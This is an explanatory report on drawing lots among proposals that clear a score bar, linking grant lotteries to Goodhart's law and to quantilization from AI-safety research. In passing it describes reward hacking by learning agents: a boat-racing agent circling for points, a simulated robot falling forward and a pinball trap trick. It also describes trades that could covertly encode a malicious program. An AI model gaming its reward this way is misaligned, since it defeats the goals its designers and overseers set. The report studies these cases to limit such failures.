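# Drawing lots among acceptable proposals as a safeguard against a flawed score

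## Why an institution might not adopt its top-scored proposal

Research councils, city governments and admissions offices have to choose a few proposals or people out of many. Most have reviewers or forecasters score each candidate, then work down the ranked list until the money or places run out. This report calls that procedure top-ranked selection. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) describes it as the typical procedure in science funding, hiring and university admissions. A growing number of funders instead set a minimum score, the bar, and draw lots among the proposals that clear it.

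Drawing lots among acceptable proposals makes sense only if the ranking is unreliable. Otherwise, the institution wastes the upper part of a ranking it has paid for. As a safeguard, the draw makes most sense if the ranking is unreliable at the very top, because an institution that always adopts its top-scored proposal always chooses from there.

### Scores and what they leave out

A proxy score is the number an institution uses to rank proposals. A proposal's true value is how good it would be by everything the institution cares about, including whatever the score omits. Institutions use proxies because nobody can observe true value in advance.

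Suppose a city ranks policy proposals by forecast income per head. This works fairly well for most proposals, since a training scheme or a bus line that raises incomes usually leaves residents better off. But one proposal is a redevelopment plan that would replace cheap housing with offices. The city has 100,000 residents with a mean income of $40,000, and the plan would drive out 10,000 of them, whose mean income is $15,000. The city's mean income would rise to about $42,800, a gain of 7 percent, although nobody would earn more and 10,000 people would lose their homes. The plan may well rank first even though the forecast is perfectly accurate. A proposal like this, with a high proxy score and a very low true value, is a hidden failure.

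In research funding, the proxy score is a panel's grade, and the true value is what the project would add to knowledge or health. An application with impressive preliminary data can earn the best grade of the round even if the data came from a contaminated sample. It is hard to say how often that happens. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, cite earlier studies in which review scores predicted the later output of funded projects poorly and reviewers of the same application agreed little with one another. These findings are evidence that grades are noisy, which is a weaker claim than that the best-graded projects are sometimes disasters and calls for a different remedy.

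### Goodhart's law

The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its connection with what it measures once people use it as a target. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. According to the paper, it remained folk wisdom until a few recent attempts to formulate it mathematically.

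*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Some of the standard examples come from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on.

- Regressional: the score equals true value plus noise, so whatever comes out on top probably owes part of its place to luck, much as a basketball team drafted on height alone will play worse than its height suggests.
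- Extremal: very high scores lie in a region where the usual relation between score and value breaks down, as when a wind gauge under-reads any gale stronger than its design allows.
- Causal: the institution pushes up the score by a route that does not run through the goal, like someone who carries an umbrella in order to make it rain.
- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own learn what the score rewards and supply exactly that, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of Indians under British rule who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

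A random draw is most likely to help against extremal error, where the score is badly wrong about a few extreme proposals but adequate for the rest. The institution does not need to know which few they are. A draw does very little against regressional error. If the error is plain noise of the same size for every proposal, the top-scored proposal tends to fall short of its score but is still the best bet, so drawing a lower one loses expected value. Demski and Garrabrant describe a statistical remedy for that case, which is to shrink each score toward the typical value before acting on it. Causal error mostly survives a draw too, since a mistaken belief about what raises welfare will tend to affect the whole list, though Manheim and Garrabrant note that extreme interventions can do worse than moderate ones. Under adversarial error, a draw gives a doctored top-scored proposal one chance among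 several instead of certain adoption, but its sponsor now only has to reach the threshold for entering the draw, and can perhaps enter more than once.

A lottery among proposals that clear a minimum score selects less strongly on the score than picking the top one, but it still selects on it. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection as this kind of cut-off, in which the decision-maker permits only options that score at least some number *c*. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the four forms of Goodhart's law tend to set in at successively stronger levels of optimization, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Picking the best of a few dozen proposals is fairly weak optimization, so an institution that does only this may suffer mainly from noise (the regressional form), which a lottery helps with least, unless the proposers have already searched through thousands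 of options for one that scores well.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which increasing the measure further does not help the true goal, from a strong one, under which it does damage. Which law applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how likely very large gaps between measure and goal are. Under the weak law, an institution that always takes the top proposal only wastes some effort, so the case for a safeguard rests on the strong law.

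### Quantilization

Research on AI safety produced a decision rule for this situation. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI, was concerned with software agents that maximize an incompletely specified goal. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work in November 2015, gives the example of a system told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The forum index *Quantilization* dates Taylor's online post setting out the rule to 28 September 2015 and a second post to 9 January 2016. She presented the full paper at a workshop of the AAAI-16 conference on artificial intelligence.

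A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a spread of options that the designer assumes to be tolerably safe on average. For an AI system, this might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these options by proxy score, discards all but the top fraction *q*, and draws at random from those that remain. With *q* = 0.1, it draws from the best-scoring tenth. With *q* = 1, it samples from the whole base distribution, and as *q* shrinks toward zero, it approaches ordinary maximization.

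Demski and Garrabrant compare the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who takes an apple at random will very likely get a good one, even if they can't vouch for any single apple, but searching hard for the apple that scores highest on a flawed test gives no such assurance. Taylor proved a version of this: the expected harm from a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 is at most ten times that of sampling the base distribution, and with *q* = 0.01 at most a hundred times.

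The weak point of this safeguard is the set of options it draws from. MIRI acknowledged from the start that everything depends on how the designer specifies the base distribution, and that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where "ordinary" options tend to turn out either very well or very badly. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution is supposed to come from. The question is harder for an institution because its base distribution is the pool, meaning all the proposals submitted for one decision, and applicants determine what is in the pool, not the institution.

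### Partial lotteries

A research council can build something close to a quantilizer with a spreadsheet, and one had been doing so for two years when Taylor's first post appeared. *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build, which may be right for AI systems.

A partial lottery is a selection procedure that combines evaluation with a random draw. The idea was in print in Britain by February 1998. *Let's have a grant lottery* (1998), a letter published in Times Higher Education on 13 February, welcomed a proposal that Les Allen had made in the same paper a week earlier. The letter-writer, a former member of a grants board at the Economic and Social Research Council, had once suggested that the board screen its applications and then assign them at random to either peer review or a lottery, to compare the results. The suggestion had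 "met with a stunned silence". Two weeks later, Greenberg's *Chance and grants* (1998) argued in *The Lancet* for giving chance a role, and later advocates of grant lotteries cite it as an early proposal.

Fifteen years passed before a major government funder tried it. The Health Research Council of New Zealand had noticed that highly innovative applications kept missing its ordinary funding threshold because reviewers thought them too risky, as the council explained in the NZ Herald, and in 2013 it created a separate scheme, the Explorer Grants. Liu and colleagues describe how it works. Applicants send in six anonymised pages. Three panel members each vote yes or no on whether the idea is potentially transformative and viable, and a proposal needs two yes votes to pass. Staff then enter the passing proposals into Microsoft Excel, give each a random number, and fund them in ascending order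 until the budget runs out. Each grant is worth NZ$150,000, and the scheme uses 2 percent of the council's annual funding.

Between 2013 and 2019 the council received 394 Explorer applications. The panels rejected 308 of them, and the council drew lots to fund 56 of the 86 they found acceptable. So most rejections still came from the reviewers, and an applicant who got past them had about a 65 percent chance of funding.

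The New Zealand scheme is a threshold lottery, in which every proposal on the pass list has the same chance and the funder adopts none outright. The Volkswagen Foundation, Germany's largest private research funder, introduced a partial lottery in one of its programmes in 2017. According to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*, the foundation's panel filters out the weaker proposals and picks the strongest for half of the money, and the foundation draws the other winners from those that remain. In a middle-band lottery, which limits chance further, the funder adopts the top-scored proposals outright and draws only among those near the cut-off.

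By 2026, funders with some kind of partial lottery also included the Swiss National Science Foundation, the European Research Council, Science Foundation Ireland, the British Academy, the Austrian Science Fund and Sweden's Formas, according to Goldberg and colleagues. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example from outside funding, the 2025 USENIX Security Conference, which assigned its long talks at random among accepted papers. Since 2023, a German funding line has drawn lots before peer review, a design that *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* evaluates.

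Goldberg and colleagues list these funders' reasons for adopting lotteries: panels waste time on fine distinctions between similar applications, decisions near the funding line are arbitrary, and reviewers show favouritism or avoid risky research. The reasons don't include fear of hidden failures, and nearly all of them concern the middle of the ranking. Taylor worried about the top, which a middle-band lottery leaves unchanged. The funders' experience can therefore show how a draw runs in practice, but their lotteries were not designed to test the protection that quantilization is meant to provide. There is also little evidence on whether lotteries achieve the funders' own aims. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), an alliance of research organisations, wrote in *Assessment lotteries* (2026) that the effects of lotteries remain largely unknown.

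### Decision markets

The proxy score can come from a decision market instead of a panel. Traders bet on a future outcome, such as a city's income per head in ten years, under each of the options. Bets on options that the city does not choose are void. Each option's price is then a forecast of the outcome if the city adopts it, and the city can pick the option with the highest price. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed running a whole government this way. Under his proposal, called futarchy, voters choose a measure of welfare, and decision markets select the policies that traders expect to raise it. This is a very pure form of top-ranked selection. If the welfare measure leaves something out, a market that forecasts the measure perfectly will still rank the redevelopment plan first.

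### Forty proposals, ten above the bar

For example, an institution might receive 40 proposals, of which it can adopt one. It sets a bar that 10 of them clear. The proposal with the highest proxy score may be a failure, and the institution has no way of telling.

Suppose that ten of 40 proposals clear the bar and that the top-scored one would be a failure. Top-ranked selection adopts the failure for certain, a lottery among the ten adopts it with probability 1/10, and a lottery among all 40 adopts it with probability 1/40. The threshold lottery is therefore four times as likely to adopt the failure as a draw from all 40, and top-ranked selection is forty times as likely. In Taylor's terms, an institution using the threshold lottery acts as a quantilizer with *q* = 10/40, or one quarter. Strictly, a quantilizer fixes the fraction in advance and a bar fixes the score, but with these numbers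 both select the same ten proposals.

But if the first-ranked proposal is sound and really is the best of the 40, an institution that draws lots passes it over nine times in ten. A bad proposal in sixth place, which would never be chosen under the old rule, also has one chance in ten of being drawn. How well the draw avoids the proposals on which the score fails worst, and how much true value it gives up, depends on whether failures are concentrated at the very top of the ranking or scattered through the pass list. It also depends on whether the people who write proposals change what they submit once they know about the draw.

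## What the draw guarantees, and for how many decisions

In the 40-proposal example, the lottery among the ten above the bar has a 10 percent chance of adopting the hidden failure, four times the risk of a draw from the whole pool. No other arrangement of harmful and harmless proposals among the 40 would raise that multiple. Taylor proved this limit for quantilizers in general. Her guarantee covers a single decision and measures harm relative to the base distribution, so it protects an institution that runs a lottery every year less than the 10 percent suggests.

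### The cap on each option's probability

Each option *a* has probability *p*(*a*) under the base distribution. In a pool of 40 equally likely proposals, *p*(*a*) is 1/40 for each. A quantilizer with fraction *q* starts from the highest proxy score and works down, giving each option the probability *p*(*a*)/*q* until the probabilities add up to one. The option at the cut-off may get a smaller probability to keep the total at one, and every option below it gets zero. With *q* = 1/4, each of the top ten proposals gets (1/40)/(1/4), or 1/10.

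Taylor derived this rule from a condition on cost. Suppose every option has a hidden cost *c*(*a*), and the designer knows only that it is zero or positive. The designer can't guarantee a low cost, because the base distribution might itself have a high expected cost. But the designer can require that, for every possible cost function, the rule's expected cost be at most 1/*q* times that of drawing from the base distribution.

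The condition is strict because it must hold for every cost function. Suppose a rule picks some option *a* with probability above *p*(*a*)/*q*, and let the cost be 1/*p*(*a*) for that option and zero for all others. A draw from the base distribution then has an expected cost of *p*(*a*) × 1/*p*(*a*) = 1, while the rule's expected cost is above 1/*q*, which breaks the condition. So no option may get more than 1/*q* times its base probability, and an option that the base distribution never produces must get probability zero.

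The converse is easier to prove. If every option is within the cap, multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and summing over all options gives the cost condition. This step requires that costs are never negative, an assumption that causes problems later.

The rule that scores best within the cap gives the top-scored option as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next option, and so on until the probability runs out. Moving probability from a higher-scored option to a lower-scored one would reduce the expected score. This rule is the quantilizer, which is why MIRI could describe quantilization as optimal among the strategies that limit expected harm in this sense.

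The bound describes the worst case. If one of the 40 proposals would do 100 units of harm, a draw from the whole pool has an expected harm of 2.5 units. A draw from the ten on the pass list has an expected harm of 10 units if the harmful proposal is among them, and zero if it isn't.

Choosing the top-ranked proposal has a bound of the same kind, with *q* = 1/40 and a multiple of 40. The multiple is this low because the pool is small. A city choosing from 40 proposals can end up at most 40 times worse than a random pick from them, while a software agent that searches a billion actions for the best one can end up a billion times worse than its base distribution. The lottery lowers the city's multiple from 40 to 4, which is worth having but is a much smaller improvement than the one Taylor had in mind for AI.

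A year's pool is only a sample of the proposals that people might have sent in, but the bound still holds. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, suggests approximating a quantilizer in much the same way, by sampling a number of options from a safe distribution and picking at random from the best. Suppose *n* entries come independently from some wider distribution and the institution draws one winner from the top *m*. A given option appears *n* × *p*(*a*) times on average, and each copy has at most a 1/*m* chance of adoption, so the option's overall probability is at most *n*/*m* times *p*(*a*). With 40 entries, ten of which pass, the multiple is again four. This assumes that announcing a lottery doesn't change the wider distribution, which is doubtful if proposers read the rules.

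### A score that is right on average

Taylor also interpreted the rule in a way closer to how an institution would think about its score. Suppose the designer knows only that the gap between proxy score and true value, averaged over the base distribution, is at most *e*. An adversary who knows the selection rule then picks the worst true values consistent with that limit. The adversary uses all of the permitted error to make proposals worse than their scores, preferably those whose probability the rule raises most. A quantilizer raises no option's probability by more than a factor of 1/*q*, so the adversary can reduce the expected true value by at most *e*/*q*. The guaranteed expected true value is therefore the average score of the options in the draw, minus *e*/*q*.

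Taylor showed that the best rule against this adversary is always a quantilizer for some value of *q*, and that the designer should do nothing if even the best guarantee is negative.

As an illustration, suppose that scores run to 100, the top proposal scores 95, the ten on the pass list average 80, and all 40 average 50. The guaranteed true values then depend on the average error like this:

| Average error over the pool | Top-scored proposal | Lottery among ten | Draw from all 40 |
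|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 85 | 79 | 49.75 |
| 2 points | 15 | 72 | 48 |
| 12 points | −385 | 32 | 38 |

If the average error over 40 proposals is 2 points, the total error is 80 points, and the adversary can put all of it on the top-ranked proposal. The lottery has the best guarantee of the three rules when the average error is between about 0.4 and 10 points. The institution should trust its ranking if the average error is smaller than that, and ignore the ranking if it is larger.

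These guarantees cover the worst case, and actual results will usually be better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true performance in a class of behaviours from the gap a particular optimizer reaches, which also depends on its search method and budget. The paper also suggests subtracting the gap at the starting point, to distinguish existing error from error that optimization has amplified. In the middle row of the table, the pool's own error is 2 points and the lottery's worst-case error is 8, so selection accounts for the other 6.

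Nobody knows *e*, a problem Demski and Garrabrant raise for quantilization in general. The designer can turn up a setting that appears to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. An institution that raises its bar will see a higher average score on the pass list every time, but it won't see the error.

Later theory supports the idea that moderate pressure can beat both extremes, but it doesn't identify the best setting. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of selection rules with a single parameter controlling the pressure, increasing the pressure raises true reward throughout, lowers it throughout, or reverses its effect once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy does worse than one acting on no information about the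 goal, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. If the agent's capability is limited tightly enough, some proxy with only a little information does improve on present performance. This result shows only that such a proxy exists, so an institution can't be sure that its own score is one.

A condition on correlation can restrain the adversary instead of one on average error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward. A funder with past grades and outcomes might find a correlation easier to estimate than an average error, although it would have outcomes only for the proposals it funded.

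### A fixed bar in place of a fixed fraction

Most institutions set a minimum score in advance and then see how many proposals clear it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analysed a quantilizer that works this way. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a reward signal. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward. They call a state corrupt if the two differ. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

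Their agent first visits every state. It then lists the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ and picks one of them uniformly at random. This is a threshold lottery, except that the agent then stays in the state it picked.

The guarantee limits regret, the gap between the agent's average true reward and what it could get if it knew all the true rewards. Suppose at most *b* of the *N* states are corrupt and *m* states clear the threshold. (The paper writes *q* instead of *b*, unrelated to a quantilizer's fraction.) At worst, all the corrupt states clear the threshold and have a true reward of zero. The agent then picks a sound state with probability 1 − *b*/*m* and gets at least δ from it. Since no agent can average more than 1, the regret is at most 1 − δ(1 − *b*/*m*).

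A higher threshold makes the sound states better but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. To find the best threshold, Everitt and colleagues assume that, for any level δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half the states must have a true reward of 1/2 or more. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and remain there. At least (1 − δ)*N* states then clear a threshold of δ, the best threshold is 1 − √(*b*/*N*), and the regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(*b*/*N*))². If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, this bound is about 0.06.

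With 40 proposals the guarantee is weaker. If one proposal is corrupt, the best bar is 0.84, about six proposals score above it, and the draw guarantees an expected true value of 0.71. If four are corrupt, the best bar is 0.68, about 13 proposals score above it, and the guarantee falls to 0.47. An institution that trusts its score less should therefore lower its bar, so that the extra sound proposals dilute the corrupt ones, though I suspect most committees would raise it.

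 The same logic explains why the bound becomes worthless when the corrupt proposals are as numerous as the pass list is long.

Two agents that don't randomize do far worse under the same assumptions. One maximizes observed reward, and the other treats observed reward as evidence about true reward. Everitt and colleagues show that both can suffer nearly the greatest possible regret. Even the second agent can't tell corrupt states from sound ones, so it settles on whichever observed reward looks most promising, and that reward may come from a corrupt state. If corruption has no limits, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum.

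The draw also depends on corrupt states being concentrated at the top of the ranking. If they were spread randomly among the high scorers, choosing the top one would be no riskier than choosing any other, and randomization would achieve nothing, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Whether some fixed choice could do as well as a draw is a separate question.

How far the threshold must be below the best score depends on how much more cheating scores than honest play. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues guess that a threshold about 20 percent below the best score would include a large range of winning strategies. If cheating scores five times as much as honest play, the threshold must be much lower to include honest strategies.

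The result also depends on what the agent randomizes over. In one of their examples, a single action leads to a sound state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. An agent that randomizes its choice of action nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, whereas the threshold agent draws between the two states and avoids the corrupt one half the time. A lottery among proposals has the same problem as the first agent if one bad project holds many tickets.

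Everitt and colleagues also ran a small simulation on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, while one, two or four goal tiles gave a true reward of 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard method that maximizes observed reward, got a true reward of at most 0.03 in all three versions. With four goal tiles, the threshold agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 depending on δ, close to the 0.72 that a fair draw among five tiles would give. With one goal tile, a fair draw between two tiles would give 0.45, but the agent got 0.38 at the lowest threshold and only 0.05 at the highest, so the program evidently departed from the idealized agent. Even so, the results show how much the agent's true reward depends on having several sound options above the threshold.

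### Several winners or a short pass list

Institutions often adopt more than one proposal per round. Suppose *m* proposals are acceptable and the institution draws *k* of them by lot. Each acceptable proposal then has probability *k*/*m* of being adopted. If the top-ranked proposal is a hidden failure, the draw adopts it with that probability, whereas choosing the *k* highest-ranked proposals would adopt it for certain.

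With ten proposals on the pass list, the risk is 10 percent if one wins, 50 percent if five win, and 90 percent if nine win. If the institution can fund all ten, the lottery adopts the same proposals as top-ranked selection. In New Zealand's Explorer Grants, about 65 percent of acceptable applications won funding, so the draw would have removed only about a third of the risk.

Taylor's multiple doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on the number of winners. Drawing *k* winners from the whole pool adopts each proposal with probability *k*/*n*, so the lottery's risk is *n*/*m* times that of the whole-pool draw for any *k*. With ten winners and ten passers, the multiple is still four, but the lottery no longer offers any protection because it is certain to adopt the failure. The whole-pool draw adopts it with probability 25 percent.

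If *h* of the *m* passers are hidden failures, the institution adopts *h* × *k*/*m* of them on average. If it draws three winners from ten passers, two of which are hidden failures, it has a 53 percent chance of adopting at least one failure.

A fixed bar also gives less protection in years when few proposals clear it. If only two of 40 clear it and one is a hidden failure, a single draw adopts the failure with probability 50 percent, and the multiple is 20 instead of four. If only one clears it, that proposal wins automatically, and it may well be the failure. A quantilizer avoids this by fixing the fraction in advance, though it may then have to admit weak proposals. An institution with a fixed bar could get some of the same protection by requiring a minimum number of proposals to clear the bar before it holds a draw.

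### When unscored effects can also be good

The cost condition allows hidden harms but no hidden benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, allows both. He treats true value as the proxy score plus an unscored remainder, which he assumes averages no worse than −*e* over the base distribution. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on how high and how low the remainder can go.

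- If unscored effects can hurt without limit but help by at most *c*, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. It is the average score of the options in the draw, minus *e*/*q*, minus *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*.
- If unscored effects can help without limit but hurt by at most *c*, the best guarantee comes from one of the extremes. Adopting the top-scored option guarantees its score minus *c*, and imitation, which means drawing from the base distribution unchanged, guarantees the average base score minus *e*.
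- If unscored effects have no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

Harms and benefits can cancel out in the average. Suppose one of the 40 proposals would do 1,000 units of unscored harm and another would do 1,000 units of unscored good. A draw from the whole pool has an expected unscored effect of zero, so the pool looks safe. But if the harmful proposal clears the bar and the beneficial one doesn't, the lottery among ten has an expected unscored effect of −100, and no multiple of the pool's zero average can bound that harm.

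Research funding looks more like the case in which plain optimization or plain imitation does better. An ordinary project can at worst waste its budget (work on dangerous pathogens is an exception), while an unexpected discovery can be worth far more than any panel's grade indicated. The redevelopment plan that drives out 10,000 people is closer to Taylor's assumption, since it could do far more damage than its income forecast shows. So the guarantee seems to fit public policies better than research projects, even though it is research funders that have adopted lotteries.

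Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, with human play as the base distribution. In each, he gave the learner a proxy that differed from the real goal.

- In Mountain Car, the goal was to drive a car out of a valley quickly, and the proxy was how far right the car was. A learner maximizing the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line.
- In Hopper, the goal was for a simulated robot to stay up and move forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. The maximizing learner leaned forward and fell over.
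- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and the goal was a high score without a known trick in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers. The maximizing learner used the trick.

The quantilizers beat the maximizing learner in all three tasks, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation of the human players. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger *q* did not do much better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

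The pattern doesn't match the theory either. Only Video Pinball met the condition for a guarantee, because the unscored part there was purely a penalty, yet quantilization did best in Hopper. Carey points to two sources of error that the theorems leave out. His quantilizers learned from a limited sample of human play, and they only approximated the distribution they should have drawn from. A funder drawing numbers in a spreadsheet doesn't have the second problem. These were small experiments with 2019 learning methods, so they are weak evidence about institutions, but they show that it is useful to compare quantilization with a draw from the whole pool as well as with top-ranked selection.

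### Ten rounds

Taylor's bound for a single decision doesn't automatically hold for a series. She showed this with two identical games. In each game the player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/8 that treats the games separately draws a number above 0.875 in both, which happens under the base distribution with a probability of only 1/64. If only such pairs have a cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is 64 times that of the base distribution.

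A quantilizer that ranks *pairs* by their total earnings does better than separate draws. It draws from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which make up an eighth of all pairs, so its cost is at most 8 times the base. With separate draws, the multiple compounds to 1/*q* raised to the number of rounds. At *q* = 1/4, ten rounds give a multiple of about a million.

The same thing happens inside a single round with several winners. If two of the ten proposals in a two-winner lottery are harmless separately but ruinous together, the probability that both win is 1/45. In a two-winner draw from all 40, it is 1/780. Restricting the draw to ten therefore makes this pair about 17 times as likely to win, while it makes any one of the ten only four times as likely to win. An institution could in principle rank packages of proposals and draw one package, but it can't do that across years, because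 next year's proposals don't exist yet.

The guarantee extends to repeated draws if we also assume that the total harm is the sum of the harms in each round. The expected total is then the sum of the expected harms. Each of these is at most 1/*q* times its value under a draw from the pool, so the total is too. The lottery among ten therefore has at most four times the expected harm of drawing from the pool, whether the institution holds one round or a hundred.

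Even then, the risk accumulates over repeated decisions. Suppose every round has a hidden failure in first place and ten proposals on the pass list. Over ten rounds, an institution that always picks the top-ranked proposal adopts ten failures. If it draws lots from the pass list instead, it adopts one on average, and the probability of adopting at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If it draws from the whole pool each time, that probability is still 22 percent.

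Whether a 65 percent risk over ten rounds is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. If each failure only wastes a grant, the lottery has cut the losses by nine tenths. But if a single failure is ruinous and irreversible, the lottery mostly delays it. To keep the ten-round risk near 10 percent, the institution would need about 96 proposals on every pass list, more than twice as many as it receives.

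The additive assumption fails when costs depend on combinations of decisions. In Taylor's example, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the resulting file as a program. Under the base distribution, each trade is a coin toss, so a strategy that fixes every trade in advance is at most twice as likely as the base to make any given trade. By the additive standard, that strategy looks about as safe as tossing coins, but its trades could encode a malicious program. Independent random draws would almost never produce one, and Taylor thought independent quantilization was usually safe. Her point was that a strategy that does produce one would also count as safe under the additive assumption.

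A city faces a milder version when its score has the same bias every year. Suppose five of the ten proposals on each year's pass list would clear some cheap housing, and none of the other 30 would. The city can cope with one clearance, but three in a row would leave its poorest residents with nowhere to go. A draw from all 40 proposals would pick a clearance three years in a row with probability (1/8)³, or about 0.2 percent. For the lottery, the probability is (1/2)³, or 12.5 percent, which is 64 times as high, even though the lottery stays within its multiple of four each year.

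## When a random draw beats a fixed choice, and what it costs

A lottery among proposals that clear a bar lowers the pressure toward the top score and makes the choice random. An institution could reduce that pressure without randomness, for instance by always adopting the proposal ranked fifth.

A fixed rule, such as always taking the fifth-ranked proposal, may work as well as a draw, depending on where the failures are. As Everitt and colleagues noted, randomizing doesn't help if failures are spread evenly over the ranks above the bar. If the failure is always in first place, the fifth-ranked rule never picks it, while a draw among ten picks it one time in ten. The draw beats the fixed rule only if the failure is especially likely to be at the rank the rule picks, for example because somebody put it there.

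### With a trusted probability model, nobody needs a lottery

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* proves that if a funder knows the joint probability distribution of review data and true quality, some rule without randomness always achieves the highest expected utility (Proposition 2.1). In this setup, the funder sees the review data and picks a ranking of the proposals, possibly at random. Its utility depends on the ranking and the proposals' true quality.

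Once the reviews are in, each possible choice has an expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery over several choices is a weighted average of theirs, so it can't be higher than that of the best choice. If two choices tie for best, drawing between them has the same expected utility as picking either one.

The result holds for any utility function. A city that dreads disasters can give them a very large negative utility, and its best response is still a fixed choice, though perhaps not the top-scored proposal. It would subtract the probability of failure times the damage from each proposal's expected value, then adopt the proposal with the highest remaining value.

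The proposition takes the distribution of review data as given, so it doesn't cover proposers who write different proposals because they know the selection rule. It also doesn't cover funders who value equal chances for their own sake, or who want to learn from comparing lottery winners with losers.

The paper uses the result to criticize the Swiss National Science Foundation, which fits a full probability model to its reviewers' scores and then draws lots among the proposals near its funding line. If the foundation believes its model, the draw cannot have higher expected utility than the best fixed choice and may have lower.

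### Overlapping quality intervals

The case for randomizing therefore depends on a funder who doesn't trust any such model. In the same paper, such a funder has only an interval of plausible quality for each proposal, which might run from the reviewers' lowest grade to their highest. If one interval lies entirely above another, the funder concludes that the first proposal is better. If they overlap, it draws no conclusion and assigns no probabilities to the possibilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

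Any ranking that fits the intervals could then be the true one. The funder gives each proposal a probability of selection. An imagined adversary knows these probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, and picks the fitting ranking that is worst for the funder. The funder's payoff is the expected number of funded proposals in the true top *k*, where *k* is the number of grants.

Suppose ten intervals all overlap. The guarantees are then as follows:

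| Grants | Best fixed choice | Equal draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.6 |

With one grant, the adversary ranks some other proposal first. With six grants and only ten proposals, the fixed choice must fund at least two of the six best, but it can't guarantee more.

The paper also reports simulations on review data from the Swiss foundation and two computer science conferences. When 40 percent of the possible reviewer scores for the Swiss proposals were missing, nearly all the intervals overlapped, and choosing the top-ranked proposals had a guarantee close to zero. In a separate simulation with a standard probability model, a lottery optimized for the worst case did about as well on average as a fixed choice based on that model. The two probably performed similarly because such a lottery draws lots only when the choice is unclear. With the foundation's own intervals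 for its 2020 applications, the optimized lottery drew lots for only 3.4 percent of them.

This is a good argument for randomizing among proposals that reviewers can't tell apart, but a weaker one for guarding against hidden failures. The payoff counts how many of the best proposals the funder picks, so a proposal that narrowly misses being among the best counts the same as a disastrous one. The argument also assumes that the intervals contain the true values. In the city's case, the forecasters may all agree that the redevelopment plan would raise income per head by about 7 percent. Its interval would then be narrow and lie above all the others. The plan would come first in every ranking consistent with the intervals, and the optimal rule would adopt it with certainty.

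### Second place, the median and other fixed rules

An institution worried about the top of its ranking could adopt the second-ranked proposal or the median proposal on the pass list. It could also discard the top 5 percent, which is two proposals out of 40, and adopt the highest-ranked of the rest. If the first-ranked proposal is bad, each of these fixed rules avoids it more reliably than a lottery does.

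Each of these fixed rules is also certain to adopt a failure if the failure is at the rank the rule selects. A sponsor can deliberately bring this about. If the sponsor knows that the city always takes the second-ranked plan, they can submit a decoy that scores slightly higher than the plan they want. Manipulating a rule that picks the median is harder but still possible. Some public-works auctions use a related rule and award the contract to the bid nearest the average.

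A fixed choice can also fail without any scheming. Suppose one flaw in the income forecast inflates the scores of four similar, bad redevelopment plans, which take the top four places. The city is then certain to adopt a bad plan if it takes the first, second or third, but has a 40 percent chance of doing so with the lottery among ten. The median rule avoids the bad plans here, but it wouldn't if six plans shared the flaw.

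Cutting off the top can still be the best rule under a different assumption about error. Taylor's adversary had a limited total amount of error for the whole pool. Suppose instead that the institution has a separate limit on the error for each proposal, and that the limit rises steeply near the top:

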